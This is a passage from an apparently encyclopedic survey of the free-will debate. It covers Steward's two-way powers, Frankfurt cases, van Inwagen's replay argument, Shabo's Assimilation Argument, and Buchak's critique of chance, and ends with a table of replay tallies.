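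But a bored cat that spots a mouse may be unable to resist stalking it. Steward accepts this but replies that the cat can still take one route or another, go faster or slower, and stop to look. She holds that an event is an action only if, under some description of what the agent did, the agent was able not to do it. The cat meets this condition because it was able not to move its legs in precisely that way at that time. A parent whose children are trapped in a burning house may be unable to stay outside, but could go in by the back door. A heroin addict who cannot refrain from injecting could use the other arm.

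Agency incompatibilism therefore does not imply that people would make different choices in replays. The parent might run into the house in all of a thousand replays, as long as the exact movements could vary. Steward agrees with compatibilists that it may be inconceivable for someone with strong reasons for one option to choose the other, unless their beliefs or desires were different. She requires only that the particular action the person took might not have occurred.

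This makes the view easier to believe than it first appears, but it also means that agency doesn't require most of the alternatives people care about. An addict who could have used his other arm may still have been unable to abstain. The requirement is still very demanding in how often it applies. Robert Kane requires indeterminism only when people form their characters, whereas Steward requires it for every action, even scratching an ear.

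### Two-way powers

According to Steward (2020), in *Agency as a Two-Way Power*, an agent has a *two-way power* and a brick does not. A two-way power is one that an agent can either exercise or not exercise at a given moment, even with all prior conditions held fixed. A *one-way power* can only be exercised when the conditions for it are met. For example, when conditions are right for water to dissolve copper sulphate, the water can't do anything else.

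Compatibilists will agree that a seated woman has the power to stand and the power to stay seated, meaning roughly that she has working legs, nobody is holding her down, and she would do either if she wanted to. Steward means that she has both powers at this very moment, with everything exactly as it is. If each were a one-way power and the conditions for both were in place, she would have to stand and sit at once. So they must be powers that she may or may not exercise. A compatibilist can deny that the conditions for both are ever in place together, since one condition for standing may be that she wants to stand. The argument explains what a two-way power would be, but it won't persuade anyone who doubts that such powers exist.

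The philosopher Kim Frost argued in 2019 that the notion of a two-way power is unstable. Most philosophers who write about powers distinguish them by what they are powers to do. Either a single description covers everything that counts as exercising a supposedly two-way power, or none does.

- *If a single description does*, the power is really one-way. Someone can cry on any day of the week, but this doesn't make crying a seven-way power. Likewise, if refraining is just a special kind of acting, the power to act or refrain is simply the power to act.
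- *If none does*, there are two ordinary powers, such as the power to cry and the power to refrain from crying.

In neither case do we find a special kind of power that sets free agents apart from everything else.

Steward accepts that agency is exercised only by acting, but denies that this makes it a one-way power. Someone who stays silent is not exercising her power to sing. The "two ways" are how things might go when she has the ability and opportunity to sing, since she may sing or not sing. This also explains why there are two ways, a number Frost had found arbitrary, because a thing either happens or does not.

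Frost prefers a solution from Aristotle, who observed that the art of medicine can produce both health and disease, because knowing the steps towards health includes knowing the steps away from it. Steward finds this hard to extend to other knowledge, such as knowing French, where the opposite is unclear. Frost's solution would also exclude the animals she wants to include.

Her answer escapes Frost's dilemma, but it risks giving radioactive atoms the same two-way powers as agents. If radioactive decay is truly random, a radium atom may emit a particle now or not, with everything beforehand the same. Steward accepted in her 2012 book that such things had two-way powers, but she withdrew this in 2020. Water has the power now to dissolve salt now, because anyone could make it do so by adding some. But nothing about the radium or its surroundings at this moment accounts for an emission at this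 moment, so she concludes that the radium has only a general power to emit particles, not a power to emit one now. A critic will ask what about an agent accounts for an undetermined action occurring when it does. Stockdale (2024) examines Steward's attempt to meet this chance objection with two-way powers in *Agency incompatibilism, luck, and intelligibility*.

### Can an agent settle what the past has settled?

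Clarke counts cows and spiders as agents, and he accepts for the sake of argument that settling is part of our idea of agency. But he objects that "settle" has several senses. Suppose he reads about the Kennedy assassination, talks to knowledgeable people, and makes up his mind whether Oswald acted alone. At that moment he settles whether he believes that Oswald did. If determinism is true, conditions at the beginning of the world already guaranteed that he would come to this belief at this time. But he had not made up his mind until then. So in one sense he settles now what he believes, even though in another sense the past had already settled it.

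The phrase "up to you" is just as flexible. Clarke tells a graduate student that her course of study is up to her when the handbook neither requires nor forbids what she has in mind, and it is implausible that this commits him to indeterminism. Steward's third step is true if "settle" has her strong sense, but then she has to show that agents settle things in that sense whenever they act.

Steward (2014), in *Replies to Randolph Clarke, John Bishop and Helen Beebee*, conceded that adding "at a time", as she had done, was not enough to isolate her sense. But she maintained that she had argued for it. She wrote that it is an empirical question which sense belongs to our concept of agency, and that her book had assembled evidence from developmental psychology and common intuitions. She admitted that none of it was conclusive.

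It is hard to see how evidence about infants could show that people think an agent could act differently with everything inside and outside the agent exactly the same. An infant who expects a hand, but not a ball, to start moving by itself is treating the hand as part of a self-mover, and a cat in a deterministic world would be a self-mover too. Steward also cites work by the philosopher Shaun Nichols. She takes it to suggest that people think agents have the power to do a thing or not, and that circumstances normally completely determine what inanimate things do, though she has reservations about how he frames the question.

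Even a clear result would concern only our concept of agency. Steward presumes that we evolved the agency scheme because it is useful, and that the simplest explanation of its usefulness is that animals really do work differently from inanimate things. But treating animals as a special class would be useful even if they merely moved themselves and were hard to predict, and both could be true under determinism.

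She says that if physicists proved the universe deterministic, she would withdraw her claim that agency is essentially indeterministic. She thinks such a proof unlikely, because determinism concerns all facts, including stock market crashes, and the claim that physical laws dictate those is metaphysical and controversial. But her willingness to withdraw the claim counts against her position. If our concept of agency really excluded determinism, she ought to conclude from the proof that nobody had ever acted. Her response suggests that she is surer that there are agents than that agency requires indeterminism.

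Other critics accept much of her view and reject only its incompatibilism. *A Metaphysics for Freedom* argues against the causal theory of action and against the idea that wholes affect their parts only through the effects of parts on one another. *Assessing the Argument for Agency Incompatibilism* (2013) agrees on both points but argues that the causal role ordinary psychology gives to agents is compatible with a form of determinism. In a paper in *Mind*, Franklin argues that the real reason to believe that agents themselves cause things is to avoid reducing agency to something else, a reason that has nothing to do with whether determinism is true.

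On this kind of view, a cat settles where its paws go by causing them to go there, even if the past guaranteed that it would. Steward objects that the cat's contribution would then seem to stem from the earlier events that necessitated it. This would show that the cat was not the *ultimate* source of the movement. But a fire started by lightning is still the source of its smoke, and one can reasonably ask why a cat must be more of an ultimate source than that to chase a mouse. In her *Reply to Sarah Broadie*, Steward is inclined to concede that her critique of compatibilism deals with only the type that tries to reduce agency to something else.

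Beebee (2014), in *Radical indeterminism and top-down causation*, also asks for a stronger case. By Steward's account, Beebee objects that Steward assumes that if earlier conditions guarantee an event by law, they must also be its complete cause. Without that assumption, the cat might help cause what it does even if the past guarantees it.

It is also unclear how far agency extends. Douskos (2013), in *Settling and bodily control*, argues that Steward's concept of settling applies to a problematic range of cases, and that her account is structurally similar to those she opposes. Steward has to distinguish the movements an animal makes from changes that merely occur in its body, such as digestion, and she has to say which creatures are agents. In her book she includes spiders and perhaps earthworms. The agency scheme alone cannot settle which creatures count, because people also see circles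 on a computer screen as "trying" to reach one another, and Steward doesn't count circles as agents. If the question is biological, whether a spider settles anything in her strong sense depends on how its nervous system works, and our readiness to see it as an agent is little evidence of that.

### Could anything cause an agent to cause something?

Timothy O'Connor, another libertarian, has tried to show that nothing could determine a free act, by considering what sort of event it is. On his view, the act is the agent's *causing* of some event, such as a change in her brain, rather than something she causes.

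Someone can make one billiard ball cause another to move by bringing about their collision, which is the first part of the causal process. O'Connor thinks the only way to trigger one thing's causing another is to bring about the first part of the process in this way. But when an agent causes something, the first part is the agent herself, who is not an event. There is therefore nothing to trigger, so no earlier event can determine her act.

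Murray, in *O'Connor's argument for indeterminism*, replies that something can produce an agent, since people have parents. O'Connor could answer that producing a person doesn't guarantee that she will do any particular thing. Murray agrees, but compares this to lighting a stove, which doesn't guarantee that water will boil unless there is a pot of water on it. If producing an agent and arranging her circumstances is never enough to guarantee what she does, O'Connor has to explain why.

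O'Connor distinguishes properties that necessitate an effect in the right circumstances, such as a stone's weight when it lands on an egg, from properties that merely enable an agent to bring an effect about. Murray finds only one explanation for why free acts are undetermined on this theory: O'Connor has defined the agent's properties so that they never necessitate anything. O'Connor has therefore stipulated that free acts are undetermined but hasn't proved it.

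The criticism seems right, and Steward's position supports it. She thinks that bricks and masses of water are causes, not only the events that involve them, and she sees no reason why they could not be causes in a deterministic world. So the fact that an agent is a thing and not an event does not by itself rule out determinism. Murray notes that O'Connor and Jonathan Jacobs, in later work, appear to treat the relevant properties as fundamentally indeterministic. If so, they would not need the argument, but they would be assuming its conclusion.

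### Frankfurt's cases

In 1969 the philosopher Harry Frankfurt attacked the *Principle of Alternative Possibilities*, which holds that people are morally responsible for an action only if they could have done otherwise. Steward discusses van Inwagen's version of his counterexample. Gunnar plans to shoot Ridley. Cosser, a neurosurgeon who also wants Ridley dead, fears that Gunnar will lose his nerve and secretly implants a device in Gunnar's brain. If Gunnar shows any sign of wavering, Cosser will use the device to give him an irresistible desire to shoot. Gunnar shoots and kills Ridley without wavering, so Cosser never uses the device.

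Gunnar seems as guilty as he would have been without the device. But he could not have avoided shooting Ridley, so the principle looks false. Many philosophers have drawn this conclusion. John Martin Fischer, for example, holds that determinism would deprive us of alternatives but not of moral responsibility.

A common reply, made by Robert Kane and David Widerker among others, is that if the sign reliably shows that Gunnar is about to change his mind, then something before his choice already determines it, and an incompatibilist will not accept that such a choice is free. If the sign is unreliable, Gunnar might change his mind without warning, so he still has an alternative.

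Steward instead replies that if Cosser had used the device, Gunnar would have shot Ridley only in the sense in which a man shoots someone by dropping a gun that goes off. The shooting would not have been Gunnar's action, because Cosser would have settled whether it occurred. Steward says of a similar case that the manipulated killer would have been a mere instrument, much like the axe in his hand. So Gunnar did have an alternative, since it was possible for him not to perform the action of shooting Ridley.

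Fischer could object that Cosser produces the shooting by way of a desire, which makes it Gunnar's action. Steward answers that this presupposes the causal theory. But she also holds that an addict who cannot refrain from injecting still acts, since he controls the details. By the same reasoning, Gunnar would apparently be acting if Cosser's device only gave him an irresistible desire and left him to aim and fire. In that version she has to fall back on her weaker condition, that he could at least have made slightly different movements.

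Fischer and Pereboom consider such alternatives too trivial to matter. They think an alternative is relevant to blame only if it helps to explain why the person is responsible, and Pereboom says that someone who is to blame must have been able to do something to get "off the hook". Firing a second later would not have excused Gunnar. Steward agrees that it would not, but says that small alternatives matter because without them there would be no agent to blame. This is consistent, but it means that her case against responsibility under determinism depends entirely on the argument from settling, and Gunnar's ability to move his finger slightly differently does not support that argument.

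### Being the source of an action

Frankfurt's cases have led some incompatibilists to drop the requirement that an agent have alternatives. According to *source incompatibilism*, an action is free in the sense needed for responsibility only if it does not result from a deterministic process that goes back to factors beyond the agent's control. Gunnar can meet this condition, because Cosser's device plays no part in producing the shooting. If earlier events beyond his control had determined Gunnar to shoot, he would not meet it, whether or not Cosser was involved.

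Source incompatibilists still need replays that can vary. If no deterministic process led to Gunnar's shooting, some replay from an earlier point in his life must differ from what actually happened, even if Cosser would then step in and ensure that Ridley died. Source incompatibilists can deny only that Gunnar must act differently in that replay.

Steward (2022), in *Frankfurt cases, alternative possibilities and agency as a two-way power*, argues that having leeway is part of being the source of an action. On her view, an agent exercises a two-way power when she acts, and exercising such a power implies that she might not have exercised it. Kevin Timpe had also argued that being the source requires leeway, but Steward believes her version has the advantage of not assuming at the outset that being the source requires indeterminism. A compatibilist could therefore accept that sources need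 leeway but disagree about what leeway is. To reach incompatibilism, Steward still has to show that an agent must be able either to act or not to act given exactly the same past.

### Blame and having once been able to do otherwise

Van Inwagen (2025), in *Free Will and Moral Responsibility*, defends a link between blame and alternatives that does not rely on the principle Frankfurt attacked. He imagines that Henry promises to feed his cat but instead accepts an invitation to spend a week with the President at Camp David, and the cat starves. If the cat's death is Henry's fault, there is something he should have done but didn't. Suppose that was to stay at home and feed the cat. If Henry had asked beforehand what he should do, the right answer would have been "Stay and feed the cat". But it can't be right to advise someone to do what he is unable to do, just as it makes no sense to recommend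 a restaurant in Paris to someone who needs a table tonight, lives far away and has a couple of hundred dollars. So if the cat's death is Henry's fault, he was able to feed it.

The conclusion is that if something is a person's fault, that person was at some time, possibly long ago, able to act otherwise. Van Inwagen describes an ambulance driver who goes to the wrong address because methamphetamine has left him unable to remember the right one. He could not have done otherwise when he drove, but we blame him because he took the drug voluntarily and knew its effects.

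Frankfurt's defenders will add a neurosurgeon, Nellie, to Henry's story. She wants Henry at Camp David, and if he decides to stay at home she will make him change his mind. He decides to go, and she does nothing. Van Inwagen responds that "Stay and feed the cat" is then no longer the right advice, so it is not true that Henry should have stayed.

It seems odd that a stranger who never does anything could release Henry from an obligation. But in van Inwagen's story, Nellie would act only after Henry decided to stay. Henry was therefore able to make that decision, even though he could not have carried it out, and we can blame him for not making it. A defender of Frankfurt would have to change the story so that Nellie would act on some earlier sign, which again raises the question of how reliable the sign is.

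The philosopher Daniel Dennett took incompatibilists to start from the premise that a responsible person could have done otherwise in exactly the same circumstances. Van Inwagen replies that "could have" is ambiguous. "You could have ended my career" may mean that you nearly did so by speaking carelessly, or that you had the power to and chose not to. The incompatibilist's premise is that the person was *able* to do otherwise. That the person *might* have done otherwise in the same circumstances is a conclusion, which the incompatibilist reaches using something like the Consequence Argument. So a compatibilist who points out that mere variation between replays is no basis for blame has not yet challenged the premise.

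Van Inwagen's argument, unlike Steward's, does not require that each action could have gone differently. Even if every replay of the ambulance driver's journey ended at the wrong address, he could still be to blame, as long as a replay from before he took the drug could have ended with him not taking it.

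## Does the replay experiment show that an undetermined choice is a matter of chance?

The distinction between what Henry was *able* to do and what he merely might have done is also a problem for incompatibilists. If nothing determines a choice, something else might have happened, but it is not obvious that the agent controlled which thing did. Van Inwagen, though a libertarian, presses this problem in "Free Will Remains a Mystery", a lecture he published in 2000.

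### Alice and the thousand replays

Alice must either lie or tell the truth, and she tells the truth. Her choice is undetermined, so the state of the world shortly beforehand and the laws of nature allowed either. Van Inwagen imagines that God returns the world to exactly that state a thousand times. We can't say what would have happened, but he thinks Alice would probably have lied in some replays and told the truth in others, and the proportion of each would probably have settled towards some value as the replays went on.

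*Van Inwagen's Libertarianism* (2012), a page on the educational website Peped, reproduces the passage. The proportion of lies might settle at thirty percent, but van Inwagen takes the simplest case, in which it settles at about half. Counting the original occasion, Alice has told the truth 53 times and lied 48 times after a hundred replays, and has told the truth 493 times and lied 508 times after a thousand.

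A fair coin would give much the same figures. In about 95% of runs of 1,001 tosses, the number of heads will fall between about 470 and 531. Someone who had watched the replays would give even odds on the next one, and learning more about Alice's character, reasons or mood would not help them predict it, since these are the same every time. Van Inwagen says we could not escape the impression that the next outcome "will be due simply to chance".

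God has not actually replayed anything, so the argument still has to show that the original choice was random. Speaks (2009) gives this step in the lecture notes *van Inwagen's criticism of agent-causal theories*. Suppose we are about to watch replay 5,087, and it is random whether Alice will lie. That replay starts from the same state as the original, so it was also random in the original whether she would lie. What God did afterwards can't affect whether the original choice was random. So the choice was random even if God never intervened, and if it was random, it was not free.

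The rollback itself seems sound. Christopher Franklin, a defender of libertarianism, notes a technical problem: a possible world could not have had a different history, so the same choice cannot have two different outcomes in one world. He solves this by treating each replay that goes differently as a different world branching from the same state.

The argument then has three steps. The proportion of replays in which Alice chooses each option settles on a value; therefore each option had a definite chance before she chose; and a choice that had such a chance was not up to her. Peped complains that van Inwagen wrongly turns possibilities into probabilities, and some libertarians agree that an undetermined choice need not have a probability. Even if it does, the argument still needs the last step to show that Alice was not free, and van Inwagen supports that step mainly by asking how anyone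 could determine the outcome of a process that is a matter of objective chance. Hartman, in *Counterfactuals of Freedom and the Luck Objection to Libertarianism*, likewise describes the conclusion as what "intuitively" follows from the replays.

A libertarian can answer van Inwagen's question by saying that the process in this case is Alice making up her mind, so she doesn't need to influence it from outside, as she would need to influence a roulette wheel. The probability of one half describes how things stood before she chose, and it isn't obvious that we can infer from it who or what settled the matter when she did.

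### Two meanings of "chance"

In a later summary of the reasoning, quoted in Shabo's *Why Free Will Remains a Mystery*, van Inwagen argues that if indeterminism matters to free will, it must be because acts cannot be free unless they or their immediate causes are undetermined. But if an agent's acts are undetermined, how she acts is a matter of chance, and in that case she can hardly be said to have free will.

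Laura Ekstrom, another libertarian, objected in 2003 that the word "chance" changes its meaning halfway through the argument. It can mean that an event had a probability below one, given earlier events and the laws of nature, or that something happens unpredictably and without intention or purpose. An undetermined act is certainly a matter of chance in the first sense, but to assume that such acts can't be free is to reject libertarianism without a reason. Something that happens without purpose is presumably not a free act, but Alice's choice could be undetermined and still have a purpose. She may have told the truth because she thought her friend deserved to hear it.

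Ekstrom's distinction explains much of the argument's appeal. The growing tallies remind people of coin tosses, but coins have no purposes, whereas Alice has a reason for what she does in every replay. But "a matter of chance" could also mean "not under anyone's control". In that sense, a matter of chance is trivially not a free choice, and van Inwagen would have to show that undetermined choices are matters of chance. He could then be right without equivocating on "chance".

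### Clara and the hidden device

Shabo therefore avoids the words "chance" and "luck". He also needs only the claim that no undetermined act *is* free, whereas van Inwagen usually tries to show that no such act *could* be free. A probability below one might rule out freedom only together with other facts about how people come to act.

Shabo defines an exercise of free will as a voluntary and intentional act in which the agent uses an ability to select between that act and another that would have been equally voluntary and intentional. He calls this ability a dual power, and it resembles Steward's two-way power. He thinks that source incompatibilists have the same problem, even though they do not require a dual power for responsibility, because they still want to say that when two futures are open to an agent, it is sometimes up to her which one happens.

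He starts with a machine called the Randomizer. When someone turns its key, either a red or a white light comes on, each with probability one half, and nothing in the past or the laws of nature determines which. Clara can accept a bet by turning the key. She doubles her stake if the light is red and loses it if the light is white. Everyone agrees that once she has turned the key, the colour is not up to her.

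Clara doesn't know that a month ago, during a root canal, scientists hid a second device deep in her head. When they activate it by remote control, it scrambles the signals involved in her deliberation and then gives her brain a jolt that makes both choices equally probable. But this is a test version that works only half the time. By coincidence, if it fails, Clara's own deliberation also leaves an even chance that she will turn the key. So there are four equally likely outcomes:

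| | Clara turns the key | Clara leaves the key alone |
|---|---|---|
| Device stays off | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |
| Device activates | 1 in 4 | 1 in 4 |

Shabo then replays the scene from just before the scientists press their button. After 1,632 repetitions we have seen all four outcomes many times. Where the device activated, it put Clara's brain into a state with the same possible results as the state she would have reached on her own, and an instant later she formed an intention either to turn the key or not. If she turned it, the decision made as much sense to her as it would have without the device. Shabo's argument, which he calls the Assimilation Argument, is then as follows:

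1. Which light comes on is not up to Clara.
2. When the device activates, her choosing to turn the key is no more up to her than the light is.
3. When the device stays off, her choosing to turn the key is no more up to her than when it activates.
4. So when the device stays off, her choosing to turn the key is not up to her.

The argument doesn't rely on any details about Clara or on the even odds, so its conclusion would apply to every undetermined choice. Shabo thinks that rejecting line 2 would amount to denying that anything could randomise a process in a person's brain, so libertarians must challenge line 3 by explaining what is special about the two outcomes in which the device stayed off.

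With the device off, Clara's intention grows out of her own deliberation, so we can naturally say that she made up her mind. When the device activates, it breaks the link between her reasons and what she goes on to do. Perhaps she doesn't even act in that case, because the event in her brain only resembles a decision. Shabo is willing to grant all this, but replies that making up her mind doesn't imply that she had power over *how* she made it up. If she acted on one of two competing sets of reasons, we can still ask whether it was up to her which set prevailed.

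The same reply applies to Ekstrom's own theory. She holds that an act is free if it results in the normal way from a preference with "undefeated authorization", roughly one that the agent's other commitments support and do not override. The device would presumably defeat this authorisation. But an agent can fully back a choice even if it was not up to her whether she made that choice or the other one.

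Steward rejects the assumption behind this reply, that someone can act without its being up to her which act she performs. Shabo defends it by observing that otherwise there could be no determined or compulsive actions, a view that few philosophers find appealing. Steward accepts that there could be no determined actions, but she allows compulsive ones such as the addict's. If she is right that acting always includes settling something, then when the device activates, either Clara's decision is still up to her or nothing that happens is her action. But that claim about acting depends on Steward's argument about settling, which has the weaknesses Clarke found.

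### Must libertarians explain the difference?

Franklin thinks that the difference between acting and not acting is enough to answer Shabo. His 2012 reply addressed a later version of the argument, which has five cases. In the first, a particle swerves at random in a remote part of the universe. In the second, a similar swerve sends a signal that makes Alice's brain produce truth-telling behaviour. In the third, the whole apparatus is inside her head. In the fourth, it uses indeterminacy in her own neural pathways, much as Clara's device does. In the fifth, there is no device, and Alice chooses in the ordinary way.

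Nobody thinks that the first outcome is up to Alice, and Shabo asks where in the series it becomes so. Franklin draws the line before the fifth case. Using the causal theory of action, he argues that when a device produces the mental states that cause an event, they are not really the agent's, so the event is not her action. Since only actions can be exercises of free will, he takes this difference to be relevant. He accuses Shabo of a bait and switch, asking what distinguishes the last two cases and then faulting the answer for not explaining how Alice settles what she does.

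Franklin compares this with a familiar argument against compatibilism. Suppose neuroscientists have secretly manipulated a man into wanting to commit a murder. He seems not to be responsible, and incompatibilists argue that the same is true of anyone whose character has deterministic causes. A compatibilist can answer by pointing out a relevant difference between the two cases. She does not also have to prove that ordinary people are free, so Franklin asks why the libertarian should have to.

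Shabo replied in 2014 that the comparison fails. The manipulation argument is meant to show that the compatibilist's conditions for freedom are too weak because the manipulated man meets them, so it fails if he doesn't. Shabo's argument doesn't assume that the device lets Alice meet any conditions. It is meant to show that libertarians have not said what would make an undetermined choice up to her, and explaining why she fails to choose in the fourth case doesn't help them with the fifth.

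Franklin and Shabo are each partly right. Line 3 of the Assimilation Argument is the claim that Clara's choice is *no more* up to her with the device off than with it on, and Franklin has given a good reason why someone might doubt that. So Shabo has not proved that undetermined choices are never free. But a libertarian who has only answered Shabo's argument still has no account of what Alice's control consists in, and many libertarians, including Kane, accept that they need one.

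On Franklin's account, Alice settles what she does if she makes a decision, was able to make that decision, and was able to make another. Shabo objects by describing a device that, just before Alice decides, randomly neutralises either her reasons for lying or her reasons for telling the truth, without changing her mental states. The remaining reasons then cause her decision. She acts on her own reasons, and a moment earlier both decisions were possible, but the device, not Alice, settled which she would make.

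Shabo recognises a gap in the case. Once the device has neutralised her reasons for lying, Alice can't decide to lie, so Franklin can say that she lacks the second ability when she needs it. Shabo answers that moving the chance to the moment of choice doesn't explain how she controls it. The case is a bigger problem for libertarians who put the chance earlier, in what comes to mind during deliberation, as Mele's proposal does, because Alice's device does something very similar to her. Defenders of that proposal have to explain why a person who forgets a reason by chance is still in control, when a person who loses it to a device is not.

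### Could any tally show that Alice was not free?

Franklin also objects to the replay experiment itself. He says it merely describes libertarianism "in a rather colorful way", since anyone who understands an undetermined choice already knows that it could vary. People do sometimes discover what is wrong with a view by imagining it in detail, so a colourful description can be useful. But the objection raises the question of what the tallies add.

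If Alice had told the truth in all 1,001 cases, we would suspect that something determined her choice, or very nearly did, rather than conclude that she was freer than with an even split. If she had lied in thirty percent of them, van Inwagen's argument would be the same, with different odds for the next replay. So he cannot be treating the even split as a special sign of unfreedom. A free Alice would also produce some tally, since she would either lie or tell the truth in each replay. If we would expect the same figures whether each choice was up to her or purely random, the figures are not evidence for either view, and no tally shows that her original act was unfree.

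Shabo responds that randomness is the natural explanation of a random-looking series, and that libertarians haven't supplied another. This is persuasive for particles, where there is no rival explanation. In Alice's case, the libertarian can answer that she decided each time. Whether that is a different explanation or only another name for the random event depends on what else one can say about her deciding. Some libertarians add agent causation at this point, but van Inwagen argues that the replays could be run again on that assumption with the same result.

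John Martin Fischer makes a related point with an example in which a woman is responsible for choosing to raise her hand. He then adds a machine that half the time does nothing and otherwise stimulates her brain so that she doesn't make that choice. In replays she now raises her hand about half the time. Yet if the machine did nothing on the actual occasion, she seems just as responsible as before. Cogley (2015), in *Rolling Back the Luck Problem for Libertarianism*, objects that the cases differ, because in van Inwagen's replays the agent chooses differently, while the machine pre-empts the woman's choice. The objection is fair, but it supports the point about tallies, because it shows that two agents can have the same tally for different reasons. The tally alone therefore can't show whether an agent was in control.

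### When variation reduces control

Cogley thinks replays can nevertheless reveal something about control. He compares three people who each see an assault while on their way to an important business meeting. All three stop to help, and nothing determines any of their decisions.

| Person | What the person thinks best | Replays in which the person helps |
|---|---|---|
| Anne | Torn about equally between helping and the meeting | About half |
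| Jan | Clearly to help, and she has resolved to do so | About half |
| Stan | Clearly to help, and he has resolved to do so | 978 of 1,000 |

Jan would be horrified to learn that she acts on her ambition in half the replays, because she has repudiated it and tries to get rid of it. Anne would not be surprised by her own results, since they match how she sees the options. Cogley concludes that variation across replays reduces control when the frequency of an act doesn't reflect the strength of the agent's commitment to it. Anne has as much control as one could expect of someone so divided, and Stan has much more than Jan. He also deserves more praise than either woman, because Anne does not care enough and Jan cannot rely on herself to act on what she cares about.

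This improves on the simple case of Alice. Van Inwagen never says what she thinks of lying, and we would judge an even split between lying and telling the truth differently if she were a scrupulous person with a momentary temptation than if she couldn't decide. Anne and Jan also show that agents with identical tallies can have different degrees of self-control.

But control must involve more than a match between commitment and frequency. If Clara is evenly torn over her bet, the hidden device gives her exactly the frequencies that Cogley recommends. Stan's 22 lapses raise a different problem. In each, he walks past someone he believes he should help. If one of those replays had been the actual history, his overall record would have been just as good, but the lapse would look as much like weakness of will as Jan's. The frequencies measure how reliable a person is, but not whether the person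 settled what happened on a particular occasion.

Cogley discusses a further objection, that a determined agent could have the most control on his measure. If someone wholly committed to helping did so in every replay, her actions would match her commitment perfectly, but her mental states would then seem to determine what she does. He answers that a libertarian must hold that having open options adds to control, and he acknowledges that he assumes this without defending it. He also notes that his account resembles the compatibilist theory of Fischer and Mark Ravizza, who judge an agent's control by how she would act in relevantly similar situations. So he gives libertarians a reason to think variation between replays can be harmless, but not a reason to want it.

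Part of van Inwagen's challenge remains in any case. Franklin says a person is able to do something if someone sufficiently like her does it in some possible worlds with the same laws. By that test, Anne is able to help and able to go to the meeting. Markus Schlosser replies that she also needs the power to exercise one of these abilities *rather than* the other. Cogley concedes that Anne lacks this power and thinks any libertarian who accepts indeterminism should concede the same.

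### Two worlds with the same past

Alfred Mele states the problem by comparing possible worlds, without God, replays or tallies. Two worlds have the same laws and the same past up to the moment of Alice's choice, but she tells the truth in one and lies in the other. Her powers, states of mind and moral character before that moment are the same in both worlds, so they cannot explain the difference. Mele infers that the difference is just a matter of luck.

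This version is harder to avoid because it doesn't rely on probabilities. The first two steps of van Inwagen's argument would fail if undetermined choices had no definite chances, but Mele assumes only that both choices were possible given the same past. Anyone who accepts rollback incompatibilism and thinks that we act freely accepts that assumption.

Kane tried to resist the comparison. Mele (2004) reports in *Can Libertarians Make Promises?* that Kane holds that people's efforts to resist temptation are indeterminate, and that "exact sameness" is not defined for worlds that contain such efforts. On this view, we can't imagine an agent making exactly the same effort in two worlds and getting lucky in only one. Mele has argued that this wouldn't help Kane even if it were true. It also seems to create a problem for him, because he requires that a free agent be able to act otherwise *given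 the same past*. If there is no fact about whether two such worlds have the same past, it is hard to say what that condition means.

A better reply is to ask how much follows from luck of this kind. There may be no explanation of why Alice told the truth *rather than* lying, even though there is a good explanation of why she told the truth. Ekstrom suspects that the replays mainly make us notice that the first, contrastive explanation is missing, and says it is not clear that free agency requires one. Clarke has suggested that the two choices do have different causal histories, since Alice's reasons for honesty cause one and her reasons for lying cause the other. Shabo answers that this only moves the problem, because the fact that one set of reasons prevailed is part of what we wanted to explain. He also thinks our interest in a contrastive explanation may come from a deeper worry, and that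 we look for a difference between the histories because we can't see how it was up to Alice which one happened.

Still, to get from "nothing earlier explains the difference" to "Alice did not control what she did", we need a further premise, that an agent controls a choice only if something about her before the choice explains why it went one way rather than the other. Compatibilists can readily accept that premise. Libertarians who think that people settle matters in the act of choosing have to deny it, and Mele's worlds give them no new reason to accept it. But the worlds do show that these libertarians can't point to anything in Alice's earlier character or reasoning as the source of the extra control.

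### Promising what one might not do

Van Inwagen's second argument in the lecture is about promises. He imagines that a friend running for office begs him not to tell the press about something discreditable. He also supposes he somehow knows that his choice is undetermined, with a 43 percent chance he will tell and a 57 percent chance he will keep quiet. He doesn't see how he could promise in good conscience to keep quiet. But if he believed he was able to keep quiet, he ought to be in a position to promise it. So it seems that an undetermined choice is not one he is able to make either way.

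He later argues, in *A Promising Argument* (2012), that someone who believes a future choice of hers is undetermined is not in a position to promise to make it. This example is a counterpart to the promise to say "No", which he uses against compatibilists. If both examples succeed, nobody can make an honest promise about a free act.

Mele helps the libertarian by observing that an indeterministic world can contain future events with a probability of one. Suppose an undetermined particle decay triggers a bomb. Once the particle has decayed, the explosion is certain, though it was uncertain before. Decisions might work similarly. If van Inwagen freely decides today to protect his friend, and the decision leaves no serious chance that he will change his mind, he can promise today to keep quiet next week. His silence could be free because of the undetermined decision behind it, much as the man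 in *A New Role for Rollbacks* freely rescues the animal because he freely formed his character.

Van Inwagen could answer that this only pushes the difficulty back to today's decision, since an hour ago there was a chance he would decide otherwise. That's true, and an hour ago he could not have promised to make that decision. But people don't usually promise to decide something, and by the time someone sincerely promises to act, she has already decided to.

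Mele also distinguishes the ability needed for promising from freedom-level ability, the kind whose proper use makes an act free if everything else freedom requires is in place. The distinction matters because the smoker may be able to stop even though she can't honestly promise to. A basketball player who makes 57 percent of her free throws can't promise to make the next one either, but in her case it is natural to say that the result is partly outside her control. Van Inwagen's chances count against his control if his silence is like the free throw, but if it is like the smoker's next cigarette, they show only that he should not trust himself. He would have to refuse to promise in either case, so his refusal doesn't settle which comparison is right.

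## Does an undetermined choice have to have a probability?

Van Inwagen stipulates the 43 percent chance in his example about promising. In Alice's case, he expects the share of replays in which she lies to settle on some value, and he tries to derive her chance of lying from that value. If the derivation fails, a libertarian can agree that nobody controls a choice with a fixed chance, deny that Alice's choice had one, and still hold that she chose freely.

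### What the law of large numbers requires

Van Inwagen doesn't name the principle behind his expectation, but it is evidently the *law of large numbers*. The law applies when every trial in a series has the same probability of success and no result affects the chances in later trials. As the number of trials grows, the probability that the proportion of successes differs from the true probability by more than a given margin, however small, shrinks towards zero. If someone tosses a fair coin 100 times, there is about a 27 percent chance that the share of heads will fall outside the range from 45 to 55 percent. With 1,000 tosses the chance is about one in 700, and with 10,000 it is negligible.

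Lara Buchak's *Free Acts and Chance* (2013) points out that the law of large numbers applies only to trials that have a fixed probability. Someone who knows a coin's chance of landing heads can use the law to predict roughly how often it will land heads in a long run of tosses. But the law can't show that Alice's choice has a definite chance, because it applies only if her choice already has one. So van Inwagen assumes at this step what he is trying to establish.

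Buchak's counterexample is a series of replays in which Alice lies once, then tells the truth 9 times, then lies 90 times, then tells the truth 900 times, and so on.

| Replays so far | Latest run | Lies in total | Share of lies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 lie | 1 | 100% |
| 10 | 9 truths | 1 | 10% |
| 100 | 90 lies | 91 | 91% |
| 1,000 | 900 truths | 91 | 9.1% |
| 10,000 | 9,000 lies | 9,091 | 90.9% |
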